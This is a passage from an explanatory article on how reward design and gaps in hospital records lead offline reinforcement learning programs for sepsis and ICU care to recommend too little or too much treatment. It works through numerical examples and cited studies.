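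With discounting, the three rewards can rank policies differently. Suppose 50% of patients survive under policy A, where every stay lasts 18 steps, and 45% survive under policy B, where every stay lasts 5 steps. Without discounting, all three rewards rank A higher. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of +100 for survival and 0 for death gives 42.1 for A and 43.2 for B, because B's survivors earn their reward sooner. A reward of 0 for survival and −100 for death gives −42.1 for A and −52.8 for B, so A still ranks higher. Scoring death as 0 protects against this kind of optimism about untried treatments, but with discounting it also introduces a mild preference for short stays.

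### Experiments with shifted rewards

Many clinical programs use a neural network instead of a table, so they have no literal starting entries. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, showed that the zero point matters for networks in much the same way. They studied what happens when a designer adds a constant $b$ to the reward at every step. If the task goes on indefinitely, every correct action value rises by the same amount:

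$$Q^*_b(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) + \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, adding a constant $b = 1$ to every reward raises the value of every treatment in every state by 100 points. The ranking of treatments doesn't change, so neither does the best policy. But an untrained network typically produces values near zero whatever the reward, so it now starts 100 points further below the correct values. Training raises the values of actions in the records, while the values of unrecorded actions tend to rise less, which makes those actions look worse. If the constant is negative, training lowers the values of recorded actions, and the unrecorded ones look better.

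In a game, that attraction can be useful because it makes the program explore. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) warns that it becomes dangerous with a fixed set of records, because the program cannot try the action and correct an overestimate.

Sun and colleagues tested this on benchmark data that included records of a simulated hopping robot. They added positive and negative constants to the rewards of two offline algorithms and ran each version ten times. In all the tests, a positive constant improved performance and a negative one made it worse. The reward's zero point mattered even though both algorithms already had safeguards against overrating unseen actions, one by restricting the choice of action and the other by lowering doubtful value estimates.

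It is uncertain how far this carries over to intensive care. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is different from shifting a single final reward, and it would suit hospital stays poorly because they vary in length. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra point per step adds about 16.5 points to an 18-step stay and 4.9 to a 5-step stay, so the program would be rewarded for keeping patients in hospital. Sun and colleagues also had no theory for choosing the size of the constant.

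Scoring death as 0 does not by itself lead to heavy treatment. Sun and Tang scored it that way, and almost all of their sepsis policies chose no vasopressor and little fluid more often than any other treatment. But this is weak evidence about the sickest patients, because the figures cover all patients together, few of whom died, and most people with sepsis do not need a vasopressor. Sun and Tang's algorithm also limited the policies to treatments clinicians were reasonably likely to give. A fair test would train the same algorithm on the same records with different zero points and compare its recommendations by severity of illness.

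### A few lucky patients

Suppose instead that clinicians occasionally departed from their usual treatment. In another invented state, many patients received the standard treatment, one of 25 options, and 40% of them survived. Only two patients received each of the other 24 treatments. Assume that the choice of treatment does not affect survival, so every patient has a 40% chance of surviving.

The chance that both patients on a given rare treatment survive is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 24 is

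$$1 - (1 - 0.16)^{24} \approx 0.98$$

The program is therefore almost certain to find a rare treatment whose recipients all survived. Under the ±100 reward, that treatment has an average return of +100, against −20 for the standard one. Moving the zero point still leaves the rare treatment ahead. The averages are +100 against +40 if death scores 0, and 0 against −60 if survival scores 0.

Rare treatments can look good even when they are harmful. If 24 treatments are each given to two patients, and each treatment halves survival from 40% to 20%, there is about a 62% chance that both patients survive on at least one of them. Requiring a minimum number of records per treatment reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With five patients on each of the 24 treatments and a true survival rate of 40%, there is an 89% chance that at least one treatment has four or more survivors.

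The bias towards mild treatment comes from where clinicians' usual choice lies among the 25 options. If they normally give the sickest patients the highest level of both fluid and vasopressor, each of the 24 alternatives involves less of at least one, and nine omit fluid, vasopressor or both. Any alternative that looks best by chance will therefore be milder than the usual treatment. For moderately ill patients, whose usual treatment lies in the middle of the scale, such an alternative might as easily be heavier.

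### Results borrowed from healthier patients

A table stores a separate value for each treatment in each state, so outcomes in healthy patients don't directly affect its values for sick ones. A neural network uses the same parameters for all patients. It can therefore learn from far fewer examples, because patients don't have to match exactly, but it also produces a value for every combination of patient and treatment, including those that never occurred.

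Suppose that 95% of the mildly ill patients given mild treatment survived, for an average return of +90. Other mildly ill patients received intensive treatment because they were doing badly, and 80% of them survived, for an average return of +60. All the severely ill patients received intensive treatment, and their average return was −20. The network might learn to value intensive treatment 30 points below mild treatment and apply the same difference to the severely ill. It would then value mild treatment for them at −20 + 30 = +10. If only 10% of them would survive on mild treatment, the correct value is −80.

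No severely ill patient received mild treatment, so the training data contain no outcomes that could correct the network's estimate of +10 for it. Moving the zero point doesn't help here either, because the error lies in the difference between the two treatments' values. With survival at +100 and death at 0, the network would still prefer mild treatment, valuing it at 55 and intensive treatment at 40.

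Real networks are more flexible than this, and nobody can predict what value one will give an unseen combination. It may be too low as easily as too high. But the program picks the treatment with the highest of 25 values, so a single serious overestimate is enough to produce a bad recommendation.

Good clinical practice does not protect against these errors. Riachi and colleagues cite work by Fujimoto and colleagues, which found that programs can overestimate unseen combinations even when all the records come from an optimal policy. If anything, excellent clinicians make the problem harder, because the more consistently they avoid a bad treatment, the fewer examples of its results the program has.

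### How the maximum spreads the error

When Q-learning overrates a treatment in one state, the error also affects decisions in earlier states, because the Bellman equation uses the highest estimated value in the next state to calculate the value of the current treatment.

Suppose a moderately ill patient can receive treatment A or treatment B, and we use the ±100 reward without discounting. After treatment A, half of patients recover to a state worth +80, and half deteriorate to the severe state from the first example, which is worth −20 if clinicians treat them intensively. After treatment B, every patient reaches a state worth +35.

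- With the correct value for the severe state, A is worth half of 80 plus half of −20, or 30. Treatment B is better.
- If the severe state includes an untried treatment with a value of 0, the maximum there is 0. A is now worth 40, and the program prefers it.
- If the severe state includes a rare treatment with two lucky survivors, the maximum there is +100, and A is worth 90.

The program overestimates how well patients can be treated after they deteriorate, so it recommends a treatment that lets half of patients deteriorate. Its error about the sickest patients therefore leads to a poor recommendation for a patient who is not yet that sick.

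Taking the maximum also creates optimism by itself. *DeepEN* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to tube feeding in intensive care, notes that the maximum can cause overestimation, particularly where values are noisy or based on little data. If 25 treatments are all truly worth −20, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 15, the highest estimate will be about +9.5 on average. Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest tends to select a treatment with a large positive error.

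A common remedy is to use two networks, one to pick the best next treatment and another to estimate its value. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* that most treatment studies use this method or a variant, and that it still performs poorly when the program learns only from records. The method helps when the two networks make different mistakes, but both train on the same records, which contain no example of the missing treatment. Raghu and colleagues used this method in their 2017 system, whose recommendations differed from clinicians' choices for the sickest patients.

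Results from Gottesman and colleagues show how optimistic such calculations can be. Their data had 21% mortality and stays averaging 13 steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, they calculated that the clinicians' policy should be worth about 30, which matched their estimates. If every patient had survived a stay of the same length, the value would have been about 50. Yet a model built from the training records gave the learned policy a value of 70. To reach 70, the policy would have had to prevent every death and also shorten stays sharply.

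Peine and colleagues use two patients to illustrate how VentAI adjusts a ventilator: a 46-year-old man with end-stage kidney disease and an 82-year-old man in a cardiac surgery recovery unit. Both died within 90 days, so each received a reward of −100. The paper gives their rewards under VentAI's settings as +96 and +98. These are estimates, because neither man was treated with those settings. Ignoring any discount, they correspond to survival chances of 98% and 99%. Different settings might have saved one or both men, but it is hard to justify such confidence from records that contain only one outcome for each.

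### Is the reward at fault, or the missing data?

Riachi and colleagues suggest that missing combinations of state and treatment may explain the under-treatment seen in sepsis programs, and there is a strong case for treating these gaps in the data as the main problem. With enough records of every treatment for equally sick patients, the three rewards in the example would lead to the same choice. Changing only the reward's zero point would remove one cause of the problem, but lucky patients and values borrowed from healthier ones would still distort the estimates.

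But in the first example, the same 100 records led to opposite recommendations under different rewards. Because the records had no outcomes for the untried treatment, its estimated value depended on how the reward was defined. Nobody is going to withhold treatment from very sick patients to fill in the missing data, but a designer can easily change the reward. Retraining with a different zero point also takes little effort and shows whether a recommendation depends on that choice.

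In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup call reward design the bottleneck for clinical reinforcement learning. That seems too strong as an account of under-treatment, since no choice of terminal reward can reveal how patients whom clinicians always treated would have fared without treatment. The claim is more persuasive as a reminder that designers should have to justify their rewards as carefully as their algorithms.

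A terminal reward can also mislead where records are plentiful. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examined drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using records from 44,894 patients, 14 reward designs and five families of algorithms. In a standard evaluation, the learned policy did slightly better than clinicians (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early neurological deterioration made the improvement look far more certain (p = 0.0002). But the terminal reward partly reflected how ill patients had been before treatment. When the researchers estimated the treatment effect with a separate method, 75–90% of the apparent benefit disappeared, and the rest was too small to matter clinically.

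The stroke researchers were testing claims of improvement, not under-treatment, but survival in intensive care has the same weakness when used as a reward. It depends heavily on how ill the patient was at the start. If the state does not fully capture that initial severity, part of the penalty for being very ill is attributed to the treatment that very ill patients receive.

Riachi and colleagues nevertheless consider binary rewards simpler and less prone to misspecification than rewards based on the SOFA score. Few people would dispute that survival is better than death, and a program cannot earn +100 by improving a laboratory result while the patient dies. But the designer still has to choose the zero point, the date of the outcome and the discount factor, and a poor choice of any of them can change the recommendation. Riachi and colleagues also acknowledge that the program needs more data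 when each stay provides only one informative number. *medR* reports that a reward based only on the outcome gave the lowest return of the rewards it compared for both sepsis and ventilation, although the paper proposes a competing reward. Rewards during the stay would give the program more to learn from, but it might learn to improve the measurements instead of the patient's chances of survival.

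## Rewards based on organ failure, blood pressure, predicted risk or clinicians' judgement

To give the program more than one informative number per stay, designers can add intermediate rewards or replace survival with another measure of success. Raghu and colleagues' formula for intermediate rewards is simple enough to check by hand.

### Organ failure and lactate

In their system, the reward for every step before the last is

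$$r_t = -0.025\,[\text{SOFA unchanged and above 0}] - 0.125\,(\text{SOFA}_{t+1} - \text{SOFA}_t) - 2\tanh(\text{lactate}_{t+1} - \text{lactate}_t)$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. tanh roughly equals its input for small changes and levels off at ±1 for large ones, so lactate can add or subtract at most 2 points per step. At the end of the stay, the reward is +15 if the patient survives intensive care and −15 if the patient dies. Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of coefficients and chose these to keep the intermediate rewards from outweighing the final one.

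Survival and death are 30 points apart, so each percentage point of survival is worth 0.3 points. That makes it possible to express every part of the formula in the same terms, ignoring the discount:

| Event | Reward | Equivalent change in the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA score rises by 1 | −0.125 | 0.4 percentage points |
| SOFA score stays the same for 18 steps | −0.45 | 1.5 |
| Lactate rises by 0.1 mmol/L | −0.20 | 0.7 |
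| Lactate rises by 1 mmol/L in one step | −1.52 | 5.1 |
| Lactate rises by 5 mmol/L in one step | −2.00 | 6.7 |
| Patient dies | −15 | 100 (compared with +15 for survival) |

Lactate affects the reward far more than organ failure does. A lactate rise of 0.1 mmol/L lowers the reward more than a one-point rise in SOFA score, and a rise of 1 mmol/L lowers it as much as a twelve-point rise. For the 70-year-old woman with pneumonia, SOFA rose from 8 to 9 and lactate fell from 4.1 to 3.6 mmol/L between the first and second steps, giving a reward of −0.125 + 0.92, or about +0.8. Her first treatment would therefore count as a success even though her organ failure got worse.

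The reward limits the effect of lactate at each step, but not over the whole stay. If a patient's lactate rises by 8 mmol/L in one step, the penalty is 2 points. If it rises by 1 mmol/L in each of eight steps, the penalty is 12.2 points in total, which is close to the penalty for dying.

### Could the SOFA terms explain under-treatment?

Raghu and colleagues write that their reward function penalises high SOFA scores, and Riachi and colleagues suggested that this was why aggressive treatment had earned low rewards. The formula gives this explanation little support, because it subtracts 0.025 points at each step for an unchanged score, whether that score is 2 or 20. Over the full 18 steps, a patient who stays at 20 loses 0.45 points, the same as a much healthier patient who stays at 2.

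The SOFA score also has a feature that does favour less treatment. The standard version scores circulation partly by vasopressor dose. A patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor gets 1 point, while the same patient on norepinephrine gets 3 points, or 4 if the dose is above 0.1 µg/kg/min. Starting norepinephrine at 0.15 µg/kg/min can therefore raise the score by 3 even if nothing else has changed, which lowers the reward by 0.375. Stopping it too early can raise the reward by the same amount.

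This penalty favours under-treatment, but it is worth only 1.25 percentage points of survival. It could decide between two treatments that the program rates almost equally, but it could hardly make no treatment look better than a vasopressor that saves many lives. Gottesman and colleagues also saw minimal treatment recommended under a reward without SOFA terms. The SOFA terms may have contributed to Raghu and colleagues' result, but they are very unlikely to have caused it alone.

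The lactate term could have a larger effect, because adrenaline, which clinicians sometimes use as a vasopressor, can itself raise lactate. The program receives only a combined vasopressor dose, so it could learn to link the rise to vasopressors in general, and a rise of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward as much as a five-point fall in survival. Nobody seems to have tested this by retraining the same system without the lactate term.

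Rewards of this kind are still in use. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a critique of the field, compares three rewards, one of which is this formula with the same coefficients. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan and colleagues, April 2026) uses a variant to train a comparison policy. The variant replaces the penalty for an unchanged score with one based on the number of failing organs, again passed through tanh. One failing organ gives 76% of the maximum penalty and two give 96%, so the penalty is almost the same for two failing organs as for six.

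### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Designers usually add intermediate rewards to help the program learn, without meaning to change what it should aim for. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved which rewards can be added safely. The designer first gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can be any measure of how good the state is. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ must then be

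$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The proof adds up the extra rewards over a stay. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the patient arrives, and once with a minus sign, when the patient moves on. All the potentials in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. This term depends only on the patient's starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that for any extra reward of another form, adding it changes the best policy in some task.

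A quick test follows from this. Without discounting, a safe extra reward must add up to zero whenever a patient leaves a state and returns to it. The three parts of the 2017 formula fare differently:

- **Change in SOFA score.** A rise of 3 points costs 0.375 and a fall of 3 points earns it back, so this term passes.
- **Unchanged SOFA score.** A patient who stays at 10 for two steps loses 0.05 points, while one who goes from 10 to 11 and back loses nothing. The term fails, and it slightly favours an unstable patient over a stable one.
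- **Change in lactate.** If lactate jumps by 4 mmol/L in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four, the patient loses 2.0 points and earns 6.1. The patient is back at the starting level with a profit of 4.1 points, so this term fails badly.

Even the change in SOFA score passes only in part. The final score still affects the total reward, so a patient who leaves alive with a score of 8 adds 0.75 less than one who leaves with a score of 2. To correct this, the designer would have to add back 0.125 at the end for each remaining SOFA point. Discounting adds another small error. With a discount factor of 0.99, the SOFA term acts like a safe reward plus a penalty of 0.00125 per SOFA point at each step, or 0.025 per step at a score of 20.

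The designer can easily repair the lactate term by applying tanh to the lactate level, using the result as the potential, and rewarding the change in that potential from one step to the next. This limits the influence of extreme values and still satisfies the theorem.

But the theorem concerns the true best policy, and a program learning from hospital records may not find it. Suppose the designer adds a correct potential of −0.125 times the SOFA score to the ±15 reward for survival or death. In one state, where the SOFA score is 20, clinicians treat every patient intensively and 55% die. Intensive treatment then has an average return of −1.5 without the extra reward. The extra reward raises this by 0.125 × 20 = 2.5, to +1.0. If the program keeps its value estimates in a table that starts at 0, a treatment never tried in that state stays at 0 with or without the extra reward. The program would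 therefore choose the untried treatment without the extra reward and intensive treatment with it.

An extra reward that is harmless when the records are complete can therefore reverse a recommendation when they are incomplete. Here it helps, because it raises the value of recorded treatments most for the sickest patients. But if mortality rises to 60%, the value of intensive treatment is −0.5 and the untried treatment again has the higher value. Rewarding recorded treatments more often does not provide the missing outcomes of untreated patients.

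### Blood pressure

Blood pressure responds to vasopressors within minutes, so it gives the program much faster feedback than survival does. Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri (2023), in *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, tested adding it to the reward. They built two models from 20,496 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III, following the AI Clinician's general design. One model kept the AI Clinician's reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death at 90 days. The other also subtracted, at every step, one point for each mmHg that mean blood pressure was below 65.

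They then compared the doses that the two policies chose for patients with a mean pressure of 65 or less:

| Recommended dose | Survival reward only | With blood pressure penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No fluid | 5.5% | 27.8% |
| Vasopressor 0.08–0.20 µg/kg/min | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Vasopressor 0.20–0.45 µg/kg/min | 12.6% | 23.0% |
| Vasopressor over 0.45 µg/kg/min | 8.6% | 13.7% |

The penalty led to less fluid and stronger doses of vasopressor. The share of doses above 0.20 rose from 21.2% to 36.7%, but the total share of moderate and higher doses, which is the sum of the three vasopressor rows, fell from 60.4% to 50.4%.

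The experiment is a less helpful test of whether a blood pressure reward cures under-treatment, because the model without that reward did not under-treat these patients by the usual comparison with clinicians. Clinicians gave a vasopressor in 32.7% of cases, while the survival-only policy gave at least a moderate dose in 60%. Like the AI Clinician's designers, Drudi and colleagues removed rare transitions, which may have excluded the worst options. They also selected patients by blood pressure, not SOFA score, and a patient can have a low reading without being among the sickest.

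They concluded that the model with the penalty performed better. The 95% lower confidence bound on its value was 88.64, compared with 86.01 for the survival-only model. They rightly point out that it scored higher even though its reward included extra penalties. But without discounting, a value of 86 corresponds to 93% survival, while the most optimistic estimate for clinicians, 56.40, corresponds to 78%. The survival-only model would therefore have to prevent about two thirds of the deaths that occur under clinicians' treatment. If both models' estimates are this optimistic, the 2.6-point gap is weak evidence for either reward.

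A reward for blood pressure also creates the opposite risk, too much vasopressor. If a patient's mean pressure would otherwise stay at 55 for five steps, the penalty would total 50 points, and a high dose that keeps the pressure at 65 would avoid all of it. Under the ±100 reward, each percentage point of survival is worth 2 points, so lowering the patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points would subtract only 40. The program would therefore choose the high dose even if it reduced the chance of survival by that much.

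Drudi and colleagues limited this danger by giving no extra reward for raising blood pressure above 65 mmHg. A reward that kept rising with blood pressure would encourage even higher doses, although trials of higher blood pressure targets found no benefit.

However, high doses do not prove that a blood pressure reward caused them. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) had clinicians examine simulated patients treated by a sepsis model. The model recommended high doses of vasopressor and predicted that some patients would be discharged while still on the drug, which is not clinically plausible. Ji and colleagues suspected that the high-dose recommendations came from small samples. As with mild treatment, a few patients who happened to do well can make a rare high dose look excellent.

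### Predicted risk of death

Instead of choosing one or two measurements, a designer can combine many into an estimate of the patient's risk of dying. Peng and colleagues did this in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a neural network to predict death from a patient's current measurements $o$, and rewarded each treatment for how far the predicted risk $f$ fell by the next step:

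$$r = \log\frac{f(o)}{1-f(o)} - \log\frac{f(o')}{1-f(o')}$$

Each term is the log-odds of death, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. Peng and colleagues preferred it to the probability itself because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly small range. A fall in risk from 40% to 30% would save ten patients in a hundred and gives a reward of 0.44. A fall from 4% to 3% would save only one in a hundred, but its reward is 0.30, about two thirds as large.

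Without discounting, this reward passes the round-trip test because a rise in risk and an equal fall cancel out. But Peng and colleagues used it instead of a reward for survival. The rewards add up to the log-odds at the start minus the log-odds at the last recorded step, so the program learns to make patients look well at the end of the record, whether or not they go on to survive. If the designer also set the final potential to zero, as the theorem requires, every policy would earn the same total and the program would have nothing to learn from.

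They left mortality out because they could not evaluate policies reliably with it. Their predictor was correct for 73.1% of test cases, so much of what the program learned to improve was prediction error.

A more basic objection is that predicted risk reflects how clinicians treated the patients in the records. If 100 patients' mean pressure drops to 50, clinicians give all of them a vasopressor, and 30 die, the predictor learns that a patient with a pressure of 50 has a 30% risk of death. That figure includes the benefit of the drug. If 80% would have died without it, the penalty for letting a patient's pressure fall to 50 is much too small under a policy that then withholds the drug.

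A predictor can also mislead if its inputs include the current vasopressor dose. The sickest patients get the highest doses, so the predictor is likely to associate high doses with death. Stopping the drug would then lower the predicted risk and earn a reward before the change had affected the patient. Peng and colleagues' data included the dose among each patient's measurements, so anyone using a similar reward should check whether the predictor receives the dose.

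The deep learning policy that Peng and colleagues trained on this reward recommended more treatment than clinicians gave. It chose combinations of medium-to-high fluid and vasopressor doses 70% more often than clinicians did, and the highest level of both 3.8 times as often. These figures cover all patients together, so the policy could still have under-treated some of the sickest. The researchers warned that flaws in the neural network's estimates could be producing high-risk recommendations.

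They built a second policy that depended very little on the reward. For each patient, it found the 300 most similar states in the records, kept those from patients who survived, and copied the treatments those patients had received. This policy recommended no treatment about twice as often as clinicians gave none, and it rarely recommended vasopressors. Peng and colleagues suspected that the survivors had been healthier to begin with and so had needed less treatment. The policy could recommend only treatments that clinicians had given to similar patients, so neither an untried option nor a badly placed zero can explain the result.

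Predicted risk can also correct a reward for how ill the patient was at the start. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the study of stroke patients, subtracted the outcome expected for a patient's prognosis from the actual outcome. This correction shrank the apparent improvement over clinicians. It also means that patients with any given prognosis earn about 0 on average under usual care, so starting an untried treatment's estimated value at 0 amounts to assuming that it works as well as usual care. For a patient in severe shock, that assumption still greatly overestimates the value of withholding vasopressors, but it is easy to state and question.

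### Comparing many rewards

Luo and colleagues tested whether results from experiments with two rewards would hold for other algorithms or other ways of scoring them, running 17,550 evaluations on sepsis records from MIMIC-III. They compared ten policies under three rewards, using nine performance measures, thirteen patient groups and five random starting points. The policies included four reinforcement learning algorithms, a supervised program trained to copy clinicians, and five naive rules, such as choosing doses at random, giving everyone no drugs, or giving everyone the maximum.

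The best algorithm changed with the reward. Among the reinforcement learning algorithms, conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of treatments missing from the records, most often performed best when the reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. With a reward based on vital signs, an ordinary deep Q-network, which makes no such adjustment, most often did. With the SOFA and lactate reward, the program that copied clinicians performed best more often than any of the reinforcement learning algorithms.

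The reward based on vital signs uses NEWS2 (National Early Warning Score 2), which combines measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure into a single score. Luo and colleagues rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted it at every step, with a further −1 if the patient died and 0 if the patient survived. They argue that this keeps the focus on mortality and avoids having to weigh one part of the reward against another.

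Ignoring the discount, the program would receive a higher total reward if it let a patient die early than if it supported a long recovery. It receives a total reward of −9 for a patient who survives 18 steps with an average score of 0.5, but −2.5 for one with the same average score who dies after three steps. The clinicians' average return on the test records was −4.39. Deaths can account for at most 1 point of that, so most of the reward depended on how ill patients were and for how long.

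Every possible return under this reward is zero or negative, so it favours untried treatments in the same way as a reward that only penalises death. This may help to explain why the ordinary deep Q-network's agreement with clinicians was only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.33 for conservative Q-learning. Confirming this would require comparing the two algorithms under a version of the reward with a different zero point.

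Some naive rules did surprisingly well. On one standard estimate under the NEWS2 reward, choosing doses at random scored −3.84, better than the clinicians' −4.39. Luo and colleagues took such implausible results as evidence that the estimates are unreliable, which also makes it unsafe to use their rankings to decide which reward is best.

Rewards are hard to compare, even with a reliable estimate of each policy's value, because changing the reward changes both the policy and the scale for judging it. Comparing the policies on a fixed outcome, such as mortality, avoids this problem. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* reports estimated mortality of 11.3% to 17.2% for seven policies labelled by their rewards, compared with 14.5% for clinicians. On these estimates, depending on the reward, a policy could lead to about three fewer deaths per hundred patients than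 clinicians' treatment, or nearly three more.

Another approach is to score each policy under several rewards. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) applied this to ventilator settings for patients with covid-19, using 1,118 admissions to Dutch intensive care units. Their intermediate reward measured how well the lungs took up oxygen and removed carbon dioxide. Their final reward combined survival, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital. Since nobody knew how to weight each part, they trained models under six weightings, from 0.25 to 8.

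Roggeveen and colleagues trained 69,120 models and derived two policies from each, one of which could change the settings by only one step at a time. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well under the weighting they were trained on. The researchers then scored these under the other five weightings, and 44% of them failed. A policy that performs well only when oxygen uptake counts for exactly half as much as survival has probably learned to exploit that weighting.

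The check is easy to run and would suit sepsis rewards too, but all six weightings combine the same components, so a policy can pass under every weighting by exploiting a fault that the components share. One model whose policies passed with good scores was biased against a setting that combined fairly high airway pressure with 80–100% oxygen. Roggeveen and colleagues considered this bias serious enough to disqualify the model from clinical use. They found it by inspecting the model's values for each setting, which they had no reason to do from the scores alone.

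### Rewards learned from clinicians

All of these rewards depend on someone choosing what to measure. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids that choice by searching for a reward under which the treatments clinicians gave would be the best ones. Chao Yu and colleagues applied it to sepsis in 2019, and other researchers have used it for mechanical ventilation.

Inverse reinforcement learning has an advantage in addressing under-treatment because it counts clinicians never giving a treatment as evidence against it, whereas a program that learns from outcomes has no data on that treatment. In the earlier example of patient D, who was in severe shock, all 100 clinicians gave a high-dose vasopressor, so a reward that fits their behaviour has to favour the drug.

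A reward fitted to clinicians' behaviour would also favour their mistakes. Patient C had fluid collecting in the lungs, and 70 of 100 clinicians gave another litre, which was harmful. Tan and colleagues object that the method assumes clinicians are close to optimal, when their expertise and their hospitals' protocols vary. The assumption also undermines the main reason for using reinforcement learning in sepsis, which is that the right doses are uncertain. Many different rewards can also explain the same behaviour, and a reward of zero for everything fits any set of treatments perfectly, so researchers have to add their own assumptions to choose one.

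A less demanding approach is to ask which of two treatments seems better justified. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, turned such judgements into a reward for treating sepsis. They began with a baseline policy trained in the usual way. At each step, two programs argue over two competing treatments, one of them the baseline's choice, by taking turns to pick out facts about the patient, such as a blood pressure or a lactate value. A judge, itself a neural network trained on a set of preferences between treatments, sees only those facts and decides which treatment they support better. The new policy's treatment earns +5 if it wins, −5 if it loses and 0 for a tie. The final reward mixes this with the ordinary one:

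$$r = (1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{debate}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where only the ordinary reward counts, to 1, where only the debate does. Sukovic and Radanovic report that the judge strongly preferred the decisions of policies trained with the mixture, and that these policies' estimated performance barely fell.

The program learns only from recorded steps, so during training the debate reward changes only the value of treatments in the records. This could still counter under-treatment. Suppose that all patients in severe shock receive intensive treatment, that 60% of them die, and that the baseline policy recommends no vasopressor. Under a ±15 reward for survival, intensive treatment is worth −3. If the judge favours intensive treatment and $\lambda$ is 0.5, its value becomes half of −3 plus half of the debate reward of 5, or +1, which is higher than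 an untried treatment's value of 0.

The result depends on where the judge's preferences come from and on the size of the reward. If the preferred treatment in each pair is the one that clinicians gave, the debate rewards imitation, with the same strengths and weaknesses as inverse reinforcement learning. With a discount factor of 0.99, a treatment that wins all 18 debates in a stay earns about 83 points before weighting by $\lambda$. The reward for survival is 15, so even a small $\lambda$ can make the judge's opinion count for more than whether the patient lives.

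Tan and colleagues used another form of clinical judgement, the summaries that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. They used a large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to score intensive care stays for sepsis from 1 to 5 based on these summaries. A score of 1 means death after a rapid or possibly preventable decline, 2 means death after a long and largely irreversible illness, and 3 to 5 mean survival with increasingly good recovery. Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries, and their scores matched the model's almost as closely as they matched one another's (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

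The researchers then paired better stays with worse ones and trained a neural network to give each step a reward, so that the better stay in each pair would have the higher total. They gave more weight to pairs with a larger gap between their scores and to summaries with more information about the treatment of sepsis. The final data covered 25,370 stays.

This reward correlated more strongly than a survival-only reward with the number of days patients spent alive without organ support (0.48 against 0.38), and it correlated with mortality nearly as strongly as the survival-only reward did. For patients with SOFA scores above 15, it favoured moderate doses over minimal treatment, and for those with scores below 5 it penalised higher doses. The resulting policy gave more fluid to sicker patients and used vasopressors selectively. This is roughly the pattern one would hope for, and the opposite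 of what Gottesman and colleagues found.

However, the reward was higher for stays with less vasopressor, and this correlation was twice as strong as for the survival-only reward (−0.30 against −0.15). This is probably because patients who need little vasopressor are healthier and recover better, so their summaries are more favourable. A reward learned from such summaries could therefore favour low doses even when they did not cause the good recovery.

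Tan and colleagues did not show how the policies trained on the other rewards treated the sickest patients, so their study cannot establish that the notes prevented under-treatment. They trained every policy with conservative Q-learning, which by itself discourages treatments that are missing from the records. They also judged the policies by whether patients did better when clinicians' doses were closer to the recommended ones. A policy that favours low doses can score well on that test because healthier patients get low doses. They adjusted for severity at the start of the stay, but patients who deteriorate later also get more treatment.

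Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, this method can depart from clinicians' doses, because the summaries describe how patients fared as well as how they were treated. A common treatment could earn a low reward if poor recoveries often followed it. But if clinicians gave a vasopressor to every patient in severe shock, no summary describes how such a patient fared without one. The network's low rating of minimal treatment for the sickest patients is then an extrapolation from other patients, which is sensible but cannot be checked against the notes.

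## When the program cannot see how sick the patient is

Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often. If a program's data don't show which patients were sicker, the program finds only that people who got more treatment died more often. It may then attribute the deaths to the treatment and favour too little of it. This problem, called confounding by severity, can occur even when clinicians have tried every option many times, unlike the overrating of untried treatments.

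### Two groups of patients in one state

In this invented example, 200 patients are in the same state, which means the program's summary of their condition is identical. But clinicians at the bedside can see that half are much sicker than the rest.

| Patients | Mild treatment | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Less sick | 75 patients, 9 die (12%) | 25 patients, 2 die (8%) |
| Sicker | 10 patients, 7 die (70%) | 90 patients, 45 die (50%) |
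| Both groups together | 85 patients, 16 die (18.8%) | 115 patients, 47 die (40.9%) |

Intensive treatment prevents 4 deaths per hundred among the less sick and 20 per hundred among the sicker. But most patients on mild treatment were less sick to begin with, so mild treatment has the lower mortality overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The program has only the bottom row, and moving the zero point of the reward doesn't change which treatment it prefers:

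| Reward for survival | Reward for death | Average return, mild | Average return, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −100 | +62 | +18 |
| +100 | 0 | +81 | +59 |
| 0 | −100 | −19 | −41 |

If $p$ is the fraction of patients who survive on each treatment, the gap between the two returns is

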